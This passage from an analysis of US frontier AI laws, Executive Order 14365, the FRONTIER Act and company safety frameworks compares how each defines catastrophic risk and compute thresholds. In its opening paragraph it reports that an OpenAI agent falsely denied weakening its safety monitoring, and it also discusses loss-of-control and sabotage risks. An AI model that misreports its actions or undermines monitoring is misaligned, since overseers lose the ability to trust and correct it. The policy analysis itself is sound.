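Deception by a model is the only reportable incident that does not require actual harm. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that amendments had limited some of the other categories to incidents that result in harm. The theft of a model's weights therefore does not have to be reported if nobody is hurt. Deception has to be reported only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company is the first to judge whether it does. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that its agent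 did not meet this condition in 2026, when the agent falsely denied weakening its safety monitoring.

Neither law has an equivalent of the order's lower compute threshold for biological models. Both also count a model as a "foundation model" only if it is designed for general use, so they don't cover specialised biological design tools, however dangerous.

### Executive Order 14365 and the bills in Congress

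On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, on state AI laws. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes state regulation as a patchwork that makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups. The order cannot repeal a state law, but it uses several other kinds of pressure:

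- The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Secretary must identify "onerous" state laws, and states that have them lose access to some federal broadband money.
- Agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
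- White House advisers must draft legislation to override state laws that conflict with the administration's policy.

The draft legislation must not override state laws on child safety, data centres or the state's own use of AI. The order makes no similar exception for laws on weapons or catastrophic risk. Its main example of a bad law is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which has little in common with SB 53. But Commerce also had to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of disclosure duties, so the more obvious threat to them is a free-speech challenge.

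Congress could override the state laws more directly. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a three-year override, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in committee.

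The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, with two useful changes. It replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available", and it adds cyber weapons to the CBRN list. The definition would then cover an attack that a criminal directs personally, if the model's help was hard to find elsewhere. The bill would also make any unauthorised access to model weights, and any loss of control, reportable even if nobody is hurt. The largest developers would need an assessment from an independent organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

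The bill's rule for updating its compute threshold is a mistake because a Commerce official could raise the threshold above 10^26 but not lower it, even though many frontier models already fall below that level.

A September draft from Senate negotiators would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) defines an AI security risk partly as one that could "substantially facilitate" a CBRN weapon or an "offensive cyber weapon".

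### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The frameworks that California and New York require grew out of policies companies had written voluntarily. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets four main thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon. The higher one covers models that could replace the world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon. The other two cover sabotage by misaligned AI systems and the automation of research, particularly AI research.

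None of the four covers cyberattacks, although Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. A company can act on a danger without a formal threshold for it, but outsiders then have no published standard for judging the decision.

Anthropic also changed what it promises to do when a model reaches a threshold. The original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the necessary protections in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Since February 2026 the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This argument is serious, but it is also a good reason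 not to rely on company policies in place of law.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chooses risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it helps "novice" actors meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it can automate attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-protected targets.

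OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the next level, "Critical", it also requires them during development. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and European rules, covers cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control is not one of OpenAI's three tracked categories. The law seems to have led the company to add categories to its documents, including a version of the persuasion risk that Order 14110 left out. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 separately, and in its policy it declines to adopt any statutory definition of catastrophic risk.

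Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The September 2025 version has thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It takes a more tentative approach to models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches a threshold, the company applies stronger security and reviews the case for the model's safety before release.

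| Text | Compute and harm thresholds | CBRN | Cyber | Loss of control | Also covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biology); no amount of harm | Lower barriers for non-experts | Automated discovery and exploitation of flaws | Evasion through deception or obfuscation | Other serious security risks | Reports to Commerce |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 and $100 million; mass casualties or, except for CBRN, $500 million of damage | Creation or use of a weapon | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Criminal conduct with limited oversight | Comparable grave harms | Safeguards, audits, no release if the risk is unreasonable |
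| SB 53 | 10^26; over 50 casualties or $1 billion | Expert-level assistance | Attacks without meaningful oversight | Evading developer or user | Serious crimes by a model | Published framework, incident reports in 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same | Same | Same | Same | Similar duties, incident reports in 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Same as SB 53 | Assistance not publicly available | Same as SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Framework and audits; licensed assessors for the largest developers |
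| Anthropic | No compute threshold | Chemical and biological only | Not among the four main thresholds | Sabotage by misaligned systems | Automated research | Safeguards and risk reports |
| OpenAI | No compute threshold | Biological and chemical only | Automated attacks | Only in its compliance document | AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release, or during development at the Critical level |
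| Google DeepMind | No compute threshold | Yes | Yes | Tentative | Manipulation, automated AI research | Stronger security and a safety review |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow fines against large developers that break their published frameworks. But the laws set no minimum for what developers must promise in those frameworks. Each developer sets its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

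### Did the order cause the convergence?

The compute thresholds are the best evidence of the order's influence. Its reporting duty applied to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The same words appear in SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested the number earlier, but the shared phrasing suggests that drafters took it from the order. SB 1047 also defined a computing cluster with the order's figures for network speed and capacity, and repeated its odd phrase "transitively connected", which California's drafters are unlikely to have chosen independently.

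There is no sign of this kind of copying in the three categories. The state laws do not mention non-experts, barriers to entry, or the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws. SB 53's findings credit a California policy working group and the governor's report on frontier AI, and describe company frameworks as an established industry practice, but do not mention Order 14110. GovAI likewise considers the company frameworks a foundation for both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

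Some of those frameworks cannot have come from the order. Anthropic published its first policy on 19 September 2023, almost six weeks before Biden signed the order, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, after the order. But it had announced the team responsible for the framework on 26 October, four days before the signing, and had already listed the team's subjects as persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN threats and autonomous replication. Staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also helped write the two 2023 research papers that contained most of the order's list.

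A bill introduced in the 2023–2024 U.S. Congress attributed warnings about AI and biological, chemical, cyber, radiological or nuclear weapons to the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had finished its work in 2021.

Well-documented negotiations show that New York copied its text from California. The federal FRONTIER Act's wording is so close to that of California's SB 53 that it must have the same origin. The three matching definitions therefore shouldn't count as independent judgments that these are the right categories.

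The order may still have influenced the categories, even if their wording came from elsewhere. SB 1047 appeared soon afterwards and covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and a model's own conduct in the same sequence. A presidential order may also have made the subject seem more respectable to state legislators. But SB 1047's drafters could have found all three categories in earlier research, so the better-supported explanation is that the order and the bill both drew on that research. Legislators did demonstrably take the compute threshold from the order.
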